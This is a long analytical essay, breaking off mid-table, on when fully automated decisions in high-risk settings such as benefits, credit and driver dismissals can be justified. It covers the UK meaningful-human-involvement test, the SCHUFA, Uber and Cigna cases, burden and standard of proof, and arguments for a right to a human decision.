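# Justifying fully automated AI decisions in high-risk settings: the burden of proof and the case for a human override

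## What counts as a fully automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make. Lenders were using simple forms of it to score loan applicants well before 2000. Newer systems find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Some organisations now let these systems stop a benefit, suspend a driver's account or steer a car without anyone checking each outcome. Data protection law in the EU and the UK sets special conditions for decisions about people that software makes alone, so anyone who wants to remove the person from the process needs to know which decisions fall into that category.

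A decision is fully automated if it takes effect on a person without any human having meaningfully considered that person's case. People always shape the system by choosing the data, writing the rules and setting the score at which a claim looks suspicious. But an official who set that score has not considered the case of a claimant who later loses a payment.

A high-risk setting is one where a wrong decision can seriously damage someone's health, safety, liberty, income or legal rights. The EU's AI Act gives "high-risk" a separate technical meaning, tied to uses and products that the Act lists. A system's deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions, and may also be the developer that built it.

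Human review is a person's examination of a decision before it takes effect. An override is the power to change or stop what the system decides or does, whether or not anyone uses it. A contest is a challenge that the affected person brings after the decision. A deployer can offer any of these without the others. For example, a bank may let customers contest a refusal by appealing it, but the refusal was still fully automated if nobody looked at the application beforehand.

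### What the person sees, and when

Suppose a caseworker must approve every decision before it goes out. The decision is not fully automated if she reads the file, weighs the system's recommendation and can reject it. But if she lacks the time, information or authority to disagree, her approval is a formality and the decision is in substance fully automated.

Other people monitor a system as it runs and can override it, such as a remote operator watching a group of driverless vehicles or a fraud officer watching a queue of account suspensions. When they do not intervene, the system's action usually takes effect without anyone having considered it, so most of what a monitored system does remains fully automated. The override may still be very useful, particularly if it can stop a run of similar errors.

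A manager who sees only aggregate results is even further removed from individual decisions. She may change a threshold or withdraw the system after seeing monthly totals, which protects people whose cases come later. She cannot help those already counted in the totals, because she does not know who they are.

Engineers often call these arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Usage varies between fields, so it is safer to ask what the person saw, when she saw it, and what she could have done about it.

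### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Under the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Parliament added that wording in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in detail.

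The regulator interprets the special rules as applying only when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. A decision requires some evaluation of personal information. A business that accepts only certain payment cards has already made its decision, and the software that rejects a card just applies it. By the same reasoning, software that ends a payment on a child's birthday probably doesn't make a decision, but software that infers hidden income from a claimant's spending does.

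A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO counts approving a benefit as well as refusing one, and also gives the example of freezing a bank account. The parallel rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), are narrower and cover only adverse effects. If the same kind of decision affects some people significantly and others very little, the ICO wants the deployer to protect everyone unless it can confidently tell the groups apart.

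Most of the difficulty lies in the word "meaningful". The ICO expects the person involved to:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

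The list is not exhaustive, and the person should apply it in every case. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions still go out without human involvement. The person must also be involved before the deployer applies the decision. Designing the system or entering its input data does not count as involvement. The ICO adds that the deployer should record how the person took part.

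The regulator gives an example of a decision that is not fully automated, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. Its examples of fully automated decisions include a bank's system that sets credit limits from customer profiles, where staff look at an individual case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank's customers can contest the decision, but only after it has been made, which is too late to count as review.

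Deployers must also consider how much a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A manager can check a clocking-in record against what she knows of the week, but she has much less to check when a risk score combines dozens of signals. The ICO warns that reviewers may find such outputs hard to explain or challenge.

This guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. The ICO's *Technology* timetable gave "Winter 2026" for the final version, and on 13 November *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's study of online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous guidance stays available until the final version is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Article 22D of the UK GDPR, in the chapter *Rights of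 the data subject*, also lets the Secretary of State make regulations that deem human involvement meaningful, or not, in particular kinds of case. A deployer can reasonably design to the draft now, but should expect to check its design again.

Even if the final version resembles the draft, it would be hard to prove that a reviewer took the relevant data into account in a given case. Her authority and training are easier to document, with an organisation chart and a certificate. The draft sets no minimum time per case and no rate at which reviewers should disagree with the system.

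Deployers also have a motive to read the test generously. When a significant decision is fully automated, Article 22C entitles the person to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026, do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation that accurately describes its system as "decision support" therefore has fewer duties.

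Tools described as decision support may often be making fully automated decisions. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using such tools were likely relying on solely automated decisions, according to findings quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support, although the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Thirty employers are not enough to estimate a rate for the whole economy, but the findings do show that a deployer's own label is weak evidence of how its decisions are made.

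Huq argues that public authorities have a duty to inquire even when an official genuinely makes the decision. Under the House of Lords' *Tameside* ruling, a public body must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to decide. Huq would extend this duty to checking whether the AI system the official relies on is suitable and reliable. However, the courts apply the duty leniently and intervene only where no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

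### Three cases that strain the test

Applying the ICO's criteria requires identifying when a decision was made and who took part in it. The case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, shows that this can be hard. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. In its view, it only supplied information, and the lender made the decision.

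In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that applicants would lack protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not learn much from the bank, which had not calculated the score, and the agency would not owe her an explanation because it had made no decision.

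Under the ruling, the preceding step, in another organisation, may count as an automated decision even if a bank employee can open the file and has full authority to lend. The ruling does not specify how closely a lender must follow the score to rely on it "strongly". A lender that almost always follows the score clearly meets the test, but it is less clear whether one that departs from it in a fifth of cases does. UK courts may take the judgment into account but are not bound by it. The ICO's draft defines a decision as a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken", which is broad enough to allow a similar result.

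The dispute over Uber drivers' dismissals was about whether human reviewers had played a meaningful part in the decisions. Uber had dismissed the drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud. It said that staff on a specialist risk team had examined the signals and made the decisions themselves, and in 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted that account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept it in April 2023. It found that Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and it regarded their part in the dismissals as little more than symbolic. Uber needed to show what the employees had contributed as well as that they had taken part.

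In separate proceedings, the Dutch data protection regulator imposed a much larger fine on Uber in 2026, of EUR 824,990,000, as *Automated decisions* (2026) from the CNIL, its French counterpart, records. The case began in 2020, when the French human rights association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator took it up because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud, and had suspended or permanently closed accounts over low customer ratings. The regulator found no human intervention at all, and it treated even the temporary suspensions as significant because a blocked driver cannot earn.

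The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that Uber also says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. Letting drivers challenge a decision is separate from involving a person in making it, and would not supply the missing review, which the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said should have come "first". Because the regulator found that this review was missing, it had the simpler task and did not have to judge whether a reviewer's contribution was real.

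The case of Cigna, a large American health insurer, comes closest to a pure test of nominal review. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it. Doctors could reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it sped up payment to doctors, and that the checks came after treatment and so denied nobody care.

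At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, on the 300,000 claims. They may have read a few carefully and the rest not at all, but even then at most 6,000 claims, 2% of the total, could have had a full minute of attention.

UK data protection law did not govern those reviews, but the ICO's criteria help identify what they lacked. The doctors had medical qualifications and, on paper, the authority to approve a claim, but on the reported figures they cannot have taken the relevant data into account in most cases. More training or discretion would not have changed that. Even with ample time, a reviewer may still defer to the machine out of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough scrutiny. A log of time spent is therefore better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was genuine.

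### An invented benefits agency

The calculations here use an invented agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year on whether people already receiving a benefit should keep it. It stops payment in 20,000 cases and continues it in 80,000. Caseworkers currently make the decisions and err in 4% of them, or 4,000 a year. The agency is considering a system that errs in 2%, and no caseworker would look at a case before the outcome takes effect.

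| The system's decision | Decisions a year | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Continue the payment | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1.25% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

A wrongful stop denies a payment to someone entitled to it, and a wrongful continuation pays someone who is not. In the example, a wrongful stop counts as ten times as harmful, because the claimant may miss rent or meals, while the agency loses money that it can try to recover. A real agency would have to justify its own ratio. The example does not specify how many of the caseworkers' 4,000 errors are wrongful stops, and an agency that has measured only its overall error rate would not know its own number.

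Under the ICO's draft, all 100,000 decisions are significant, including the 80,000 that leave the claimant's payment in place, because the system evaluates each claimant's circumstances and its decisions affect a legal entitlement. All of them are also fully automated, because nobody considers the cases.

Adding a person changes this only if she considers the individual cases. At the pace reported for Cigna's doctors, one caseworker could sign off on the year's 20,000 stops in 6 hours and 40 minutes, and all of them would still be fully automated. If she properly examined one stop in ten, chosen at random, 18,000 stops would still have had no human review, including about 900 of the 1,000 wrongful ones.

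A manager who saw only the annual totals would find nothing wrong. Of the 20,000 stops, 19,000 are correct, and the other 1,000 people lost money they were entitled to. Another 1,000 people should have lost their payments but kept them, so the correct number of stops is also 20,000.

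## Who must prove that automation is acceptable, and how strongly

The invented agency thinks its system errs in 2% of cases. Before the system replaces the caseworkers, someone must decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. That decision depends on both the burden of proof and the standard of proof. The side that bears the burden must produce convincing evidence, and it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard is how convincing the evidence must be.

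Suppose everyone who has studied the system puts the chance that it is acceptable at 70%. If the agency must prove to a 90% standard that the system is acceptable, the agency loses and the caseworkers stay. If a claimants' group must instead prove to the same standard that the system is unacceptable, the group loses, because it can show only a 30% chance, and the system goes ahead on the same evidence. At a standard of just over 50%, the agency would win whichever side bore the burden of proof.

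The burden of proof also affects who has a reason to investigate. An agency that must prove its system acceptable cannot use an untested one until it pays for a test. If claimants must instead prove the system unacceptable, the agency can run it untested and may prefer not to know how well it works. The same issue can arise in individual cases, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme left benefit recipients to disprove debts that software had calculated.

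### The case for licensing before release

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that developers should bear the burden and should meet it before release. Under their scheme, a high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider had justified it to a public authority. The provider would have to satisfy five requirements. The article does not define them one by one, but its examples and its discussion of data protection principles indicate what they would involve:

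- **Security:** the system does not create cybersecurity risks that endanger the people it affects.
- **Non-discrimination:** the system does not rely on forbidden grounds. US credit scoring law, for instance, rules out race, sex and receipt of public assistance.
- **Accuracy:** the input data are correct, and the algorithm produces accurate results for the purpose at hand.
- **Appropriateness:** the use is a proportionate one. The article accepts that a specialised facial recognition database of terrorists may be reasonable, but considers the technology excessive for finding benefits fraud.
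- **Correctability:** people can contest a decision, and the operator has practical steps for dealing with their challenge.

A licence would cover a particular use as well as a particular system. For example, researchers found distinctive tremors in the mouse movements of people who later searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a health provider use that finding for early diagnosis, but would refuse a licence to a firm that meant to use it to discriminate against those people.

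Malgieri and Pasquale demand proof in advance mainly because enforcement afterwards works badly. Regulators often have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, litigation takes years, and a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. By the time a regulator acts, people may also have come to depend on the product. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in early 2023, which distressed many users. They think the authority was right to act, but that it had to choose between two harms that an earlier check could have avoided.

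They also distinguish justifying a system from explaining it. An explanation describes how the system reached a result, while a justification must prove that the result complies with a norm. A lender could explain in full how an applicant's postcode led to a refusal and still have no justification for using postcodes.

Part of this burden already exists in EU law. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for demonstrating compliance with the data protection principles. Malgieri and Pasquale interpret this as a presumption that an automated decision is illegal until the controller justifies it. This is a strong reading, because a controller can usually start processing without approval and justify it only when a regulator asks. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that the GDPR does not generally require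 prior authorisation, which is why they also want a licence. One precedent is French law before the GDPR, which required the national regulator to authorise some high-risk processing, including automatic processing that led to decisions about people's social and economic conditions.

They considered the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, a "timid" version of the same idea. It required providers of listed high-risk systems to assess whether the systems met a set of duties, including human oversight, before putting them on the market. The authors objected that the list was too narrow and that the duties barely addressed fairness. They also wanted the resulting documents, which the draft kept confidential, to be public so that people could use them to contest decisions.

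Licensing every system at once would overwhelm any regulator. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies, such as those whose AI affects more than a million people, and charging fees to fund the work. But they recognise that size is a poor guide to harm, since a start-up that scores students can do great harm. They therefore prefer lighter duties for small providers to outright exemptions. The invented agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, so it would fall well below the million-person threshold. Licences would also need audits and renewals, because a company can meet the requirements when it applies and abandon them later.

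The proposal sets no standard of proof, so an official who was 80% sure that a system met all five requirements would not know whether to license it. The article answers objections about regulators' capacity and free speech, but it does not address the objection that delay also harms people.

### Whether the deployer should bear the burden

Malgieri and Pasquale write mostly about developers, but conclude that vendors and users of high-risk systems should also bear the burden of proof. When a decision is fully automated, the deployer is the one that wants to remove the person, so the case for placing the burden on deployers needs to be examined separately.

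The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the deployer is that the deployer has the evidence. A claimant sees one decision, while the agency sees 100,000 a year and can check a sample of them. The applicant in the SCHUFA case could not examine the weightings behind her score, and Uber's drivers could hardly have proved what the company's fraud reviewers knew. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to get worse. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, they propose registering AI agents to identified legal persons, and argue that without such a register courts will be unable to trace the evidence from an agent's actions to whoever should be liable.

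The deployer may also lack the evidence. An agency that buys a system may never see the training data or the developer's failed tests, which is a reason to divide the burden of proof. The developer can show how it built and tested the system, and the deployer can show that the system works on its own cases. If the developer will not release its records, the deployer should lose, because it chose the supplier and could have made the records a condition of purchase.

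Another reason for the deployer to bear the burden of proof is that it benefits from automation, most obviously by saving on wages. This argument is weaker for a public agency, whose savings go to taxpayers and whose claimants may get quicker and better decisions. Even so, the gains and losses fall on different people. A claimant who wrongly loses her rent money gains nothing from someone else's faster decision.

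Some harm is irreversible. A tribunal can order the agency to pay arrears, but it can't undo an eviction. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that certain wrongs are too serious to be compensated afterwards, which supports requiring proof before a system is released. However, refusing a good system can also cause irreversible harm if caseworkers keep making mistakes it would have avoided. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore more useful for deciding how strong the proof should be than for deciding who should supply it.

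The objection from delay is that an inquiry prolongs avoidable errors. If the agency's system errs in 2% of cases, the caseworkers make 2,000 more errors a year than it would, so a six-month inquiry leads to 1,000 extra errors. The people affected are unlikely to complain about the inquiry, because they won't know that a better system was available. But the delay causes these extra errors only if the system works as well as the agency thinks, which is what the inquiry is meant to test.

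Critics of a heavy burden can also point out that the caseworkers never had to pass such a test. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, observe that legal frameworks treat meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard for AI-assisted decisions, while a growing literature questions its reliability. If people have to justify only the automated system, a poor human process can stay in place just because it came first.

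Caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, whereas a faulty software rule repeats the same mistake in every case it applies to. The human process also has supervisors and appeal routes that staff already know how to use, but neither of these differences shows that caseworkers are accurate.

On balance, the deployer should bear the burden of proof, mainly because it can obtain the evidence and the affected people can't. Since the human decision-makers are themselves untested, the deployer should have to show that the system is an acceptable replacement for the current process, which means measuring that process too. Requiring the system to be free of error would leave people exposed to the errors caseworkers already make.

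### How strong the proof should be

The losses from delay and irreversible harm can help set the standard of proof. Let P be the loss from permitting an unacceptable system, and R the loss from refusing an acceptable one. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the system is acceptable.

Permitting the system is a mistake only if it is unacceptable, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of permitting it is (1 − p)P. Refusing it is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost of refusing is pR. Permission is the cheaper choice when:

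(1 − p)P < pR

Adding pP to both sides gives P < p(P + R). Dividing by P + R then gives the threshold:

p > P/(P + R)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Relative costs | Permit only if the probability that the system is acceptable exceeds |
|---|---|
| Wrongly refusing is three times as costly (R = 3P) | 25% |
| The two mistakes are equally costly (P = R) | 50% |
| Wrongly permitting is nine times as costly (P = 9R) | 90% |
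| Wrongly permitting is 99 times as costly (P = 99R) | 99% |

Suppose that permitting an unacceptable system causes a loss P, that refusing an acceptable one causes a loss R, and that P = 9R. If the system has an 80% probability of being acceptable given the evidence, permitting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9R, or 1.8R, and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.8R. Refusing is the right choice, even though the system is probably acceptable. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.45R for permitting and 0.95R for refusing, so permitting it is the right choice.

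Courts use standards that fit the same pattern. In most civil cases a claimant must show that her account is more likely than not, which makes sense if mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio sets the threshold for conviction at a 10/11, or about 91%, probability of guilt, although criminal courts do not calculate their standard this way.

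For the benefits agency, the threshold depends heavily on which errors are involved. Suppose the system errs in either 2% of cases, as the agency hopes, or 6%. Over six months and 50,000 decisions, caseworkers would make 2,000 errors, the good version of the system 1,000, and the bad version 3,000. Permitting the bad version therefore adds 1,000 errors, and refusing the good one fails to prevent 1,000. If all errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

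But a wrongful stop counts as ten times as harmful as a wrongful continuation. If the bad version's extra errors were all wrongful stops and the good version prevented only wrongful continuations, P would be ten times R and the threshold would rise to 91%. If the extra errors were all wrongful continuations and the prevented errors all wrongful stops, the threshold would fall to 9%. An agency that knows only its overall error rates can't tell which threshold it should meet.

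The formula can also help two sides work out what they disagree about. An agency and a claimants' group may both think that a system is 80% likely to be acceptable and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how bad each possible mistake would be. In that case, more testing may not settle the argument.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the same answer whether a probability of 80% comes from a large trial or a manager's hunch. It also allows only two options, though the deployer could often wait and learn more. With P = 9R and a probability of 80%, refusing is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.8R. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it is worth running if its expense and delay together amount to less than 0.8R. At 99%, permitting the system would be the better choice, with an expected loss of only 0.09R, so the same test would be worth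 much less. Real tests are imperfect and so are worth less than these figures, but the calculation shows when a demand for more evidence is reasonable.

P and R are also not fixed. Many of the harms from a bad system build up for as long as it runs, so P depends on how quickly the deployer would notice and withdraw it. Suppose that P = 9R on the assumption that a fault would go unnoticed for a year. If monitoring would catch the fault within a month, and the harm builds up evenly, P falls to a twelfth of that, or 0.75R, and the threshold drops from 90% to 43%. Deployers can therefore legitimately lower the standard they face by monitoring the system, but they have to show that the monitoring would work. Monitoring doesn't help with harm that is complete the first time it happens, such as a death.

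A single figure for each cost also doesn't show who bears it. The agency might value a month's delay highly because it affects the agency's budget, but value a wrongful stop at only the amount of the missed payment, ignoring the rent arrears that follow. A deployer that bears the burden of proof shouldn't also choose the numbers that set the standard. A regulator, or at least someone outside the project, should approve those numbers before the test results are known, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

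Finally, the formula assumes that a system is either acceptable or not, and that every relevant harm can be given a numerical value. Some people believe that people are owed a human decision in certain cases, however accurate the machine is. They would reject the calculation in those cases rather than assign P a very large value.

### Where the law starts

Legislators rarely state a threshold. They usually set a default, which settles what happens if the deployer proves nothing.

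| Rules | Default for significant decisions | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Full automation prohibited | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Full automation permitted, with safeguards | Stricter conditions for sensitive data |
| Canada: federal directive | Depends on the impact level | A person must make the final decision at the upper two levels |
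| US: federal memorandum | Agency use permitted if minimum practices are in place | Waivers and limited pilots |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant, fully automated decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale treat this as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice later took the same view in the SCHUFA case, so people are protected even if they never invoke the right. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need an authorising law, because its claimants have no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent if they need the money.

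These exceptions do not require proof that the system works well. A lender with valid consent meets one even if its model performs terribly. In Malgieri and Pasquale's account, a controller that meets an exception must still show that its decisions comply with the GDPR's general principles, including fairness and accuracy.

The UK had the same prohibition until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Since February 2026, a deployer has been able to fully automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as it provides the Article 22C safeguards. It must still be able to demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles, so the burden of proof has not moved entirely to the person affected.

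The UK still prohibits fully automated significant decisions that rely on sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, unless there is either explicit consent or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. A benefits agency therefore starts from a prohibition when it automates disability benefit decisions using medical evidence, but probably starts from permission when it automates housing benefit decisions using only income and rent.

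Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments and sorts systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. The effects range from minor, brief and reversible at Level I to very serious and irreversible at Level IV. Departments may fully automate decisions at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The rule at Level III differs from a high standard of proof. A department can't escape it by showing that its system is 99.9% likely to be acceptable, because a person must make the decision however strong the evidence of accuracy is. The approach is simple to apply and gives serious weight to irreversible harm, but it relies on the person making a real difference. If the review is only nominal, the public waits longer for decisions and gets little protection in return.

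In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

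The agency therefore bears the burden of proof, but it mostly has to prove that it followed a process. The memorandum does not specify an acceptable error rate or how confident an agency must be in its tests. It does explicitly account for the downsides of refusing to use a system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or that would seriously impede critical operations. Small, time-limited pilots can also skip some requirements. These provisions address the objection about delay more directly than licensing every system would, but the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

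### The proposal to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data, privacy and cybersecurity laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would become easier to use. At present, a lender may struggle to show that full automation is necessary for the contract if its staff could decide the application instead. Under the proposal, the fact that staff could have decided it would no longer count against the lender.

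That would lighten the burden, since the lender would no longer have to justify removing the person from the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The effect would probably have been largest for private companies, as public bodies usually rely on an authorising law instead of a contract.

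Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have had doubts as well. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop both the changes to Article 22 and the Commission's new definition of personal data.

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after considering an earlier compromise without adopting it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's main changes to the GDPR, which concern pseudonymised data, biometric verification and the use of personal data to train AI, but does not mention Article 22. This omission is consistent with the Council having kept the existing rule but does not confirm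 it, so anyone planning around the change should check the wording in Council document 14756/26.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that a common position is expected in February. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after that, and either could still reopen Article 22. For now the prohibition remains unchanged, and a deployer in the EU that wants to rely on the contract exception must be ready to show why no person could make the decision instead.

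## Decisions that accuracy alone may not justify automating

Suppose the benefits agency proves that its system makes half as many errors as its caseworkers. Some people would still object to the system stopping anyone's payment, because they think a person should make that decision. One way to test this objection is to imagine that the system never made mistakes. If the objection disappears, it was about accuracy, and a more accurate system could resolve it. If it remains, it may be a reason to keep a person in the process however well the system performs.

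### Dignity, mercy and individual judgement

The argument from dignity is that anyone who takes away a person's income or liberty owes her a human's attention. If the decision is fully automated, a claimant may feel that nobody at the agency thought her worth a few minutes. Even a flawless system would not remove this complaint, because it is about how the agency treated her, not the outcome.

Another argument concerns discretion, an official's freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. For example, an agency might be allowed to stop a claimant's payments at once, but a caseworker might have the power to delay this if the claimant's child has just died. The delay would be an act of mercy, since the claimant has no right to it. Error rates are of little use in judging such decisions, because there may be no agreed right answer. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people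 involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and might never be. They also warn that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision.

People also claim a right to be judged as individuals. On this view, the state should act against someone for her own conduct, not for resembling people who behaved badly. Suppose the agency stops payments to everyone with a certain spending pattern, and 95% of those people do have hidden income. An honest claimant among the other 5% loses her payment because of what the 95% did.

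### Aziz Huq's reply

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He focuses mainly on governments that use machine learning to allocate benefits or burdens. Because people design every such system, he takes the right to mean that a person must consider the case after the machine has classified it, so human review of a contested decision could satisfy it.

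On dignity, Huq questions whether people feel more respected by a human official. A claimant in a busy welfare office may meet an official who judges her within minutes or dislikes her, and she may prefer a machine. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the preference for human contact may also fade. But if some claimants prefer a person and others a machine, that is a reason to let them choose, and it doesn't justify the agency in choosing the machine for all of them.

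He replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't be the basis of a right. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. English courts, for example, do not let a public body follow a policy so rigidly that it refuses to listen to anyone with something new to say. A system with no way to receive such a request would deny people that hearing even if it applied the policy perfectly.

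Huq is more sympathetic to the claim to individual judgement. Governments already use population statistics to justify compulsory seat belts, and he sees no obvious objection to using them for predictions about bail or parole. (Unlike a seat belt law, though, a bail decision singles people out.) He accepts that findings about the past are different from predictions, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show why. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen shows at that moment.

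Penalties based purely on statistics have the same weakness as the owner's belief. They don't deter dishonesty, because behaving honestly would not have changed the evidence. Huq says the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not the individual, but a claimant also seems to have an interest in being able to keep her payment by being honest. Even so, this argument is about evidence rather than automation, since an automated system could check her actual payslips and a caseworker could rely on a stereotype.

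Huq's most practical objection is that human review can add errors. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply and in some places almost doubled. The people who ask for a review are also not always the ones the machine wronged. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a shorter essay in Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents who challenge their children's correct low grades and persuade officials to raise them.

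But more errors can still mean less harm. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 claimants whose payments the agency's system wrongly stops ask a person to reconsider, as do 3,000 of the 19,000 whose payments it rightly stops. If the reviewers decide 80% of each group correctly, they restore 400 payments that should have continued and 600 that should not. Total errors rise from 2,000 to 2,200, but because a wrongful stop counts as ten times as harmful as a wrongful continuation, total harm falls from 11,000 units to 7,600, or by 31%.

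Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance. Those standards would protect people poorly if the whole industry performed badly. The system should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although the article leaves the details to later work.

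The proposal focuses on the system as a whole. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. An official who looked into the result found the mistake. For Huq, the important question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her. Audits might well help more future applicants than individual reviews would, but they would not have gotten Taylor housing assistance.

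He makes an exception for decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks machines should not make, and he accepts that many questions now before the courts are of this kind. This brings him close to the defenders of discretion and mercy. But his exception depends on what machines can do, so it would no longer apply if they became good at moral judgement. In 2020 he saw no prospect of that in the foreseeable future. Language models now produce moral arguments on request, so it matters more whether an objection concerns a machine's ability to make moral decisions or its authority to make them.

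### Objections to predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise a narrower group of systems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Developers usually promise that these systems will be accurate, fair and efficient. The paper gives seven reasons to expect the systems to fall short of those promises, and concludes that any such system is illegitimate unless its developer and the organisation using it can justify it.

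Its examples include COMPAS, which predicts whether US defendants will be arrested again, and ImpactPro, which helps to select patients for extra care. Better accuracy would answer some of the objections but not others:

| Objection | Example | Would better accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra support won't keep her | No |
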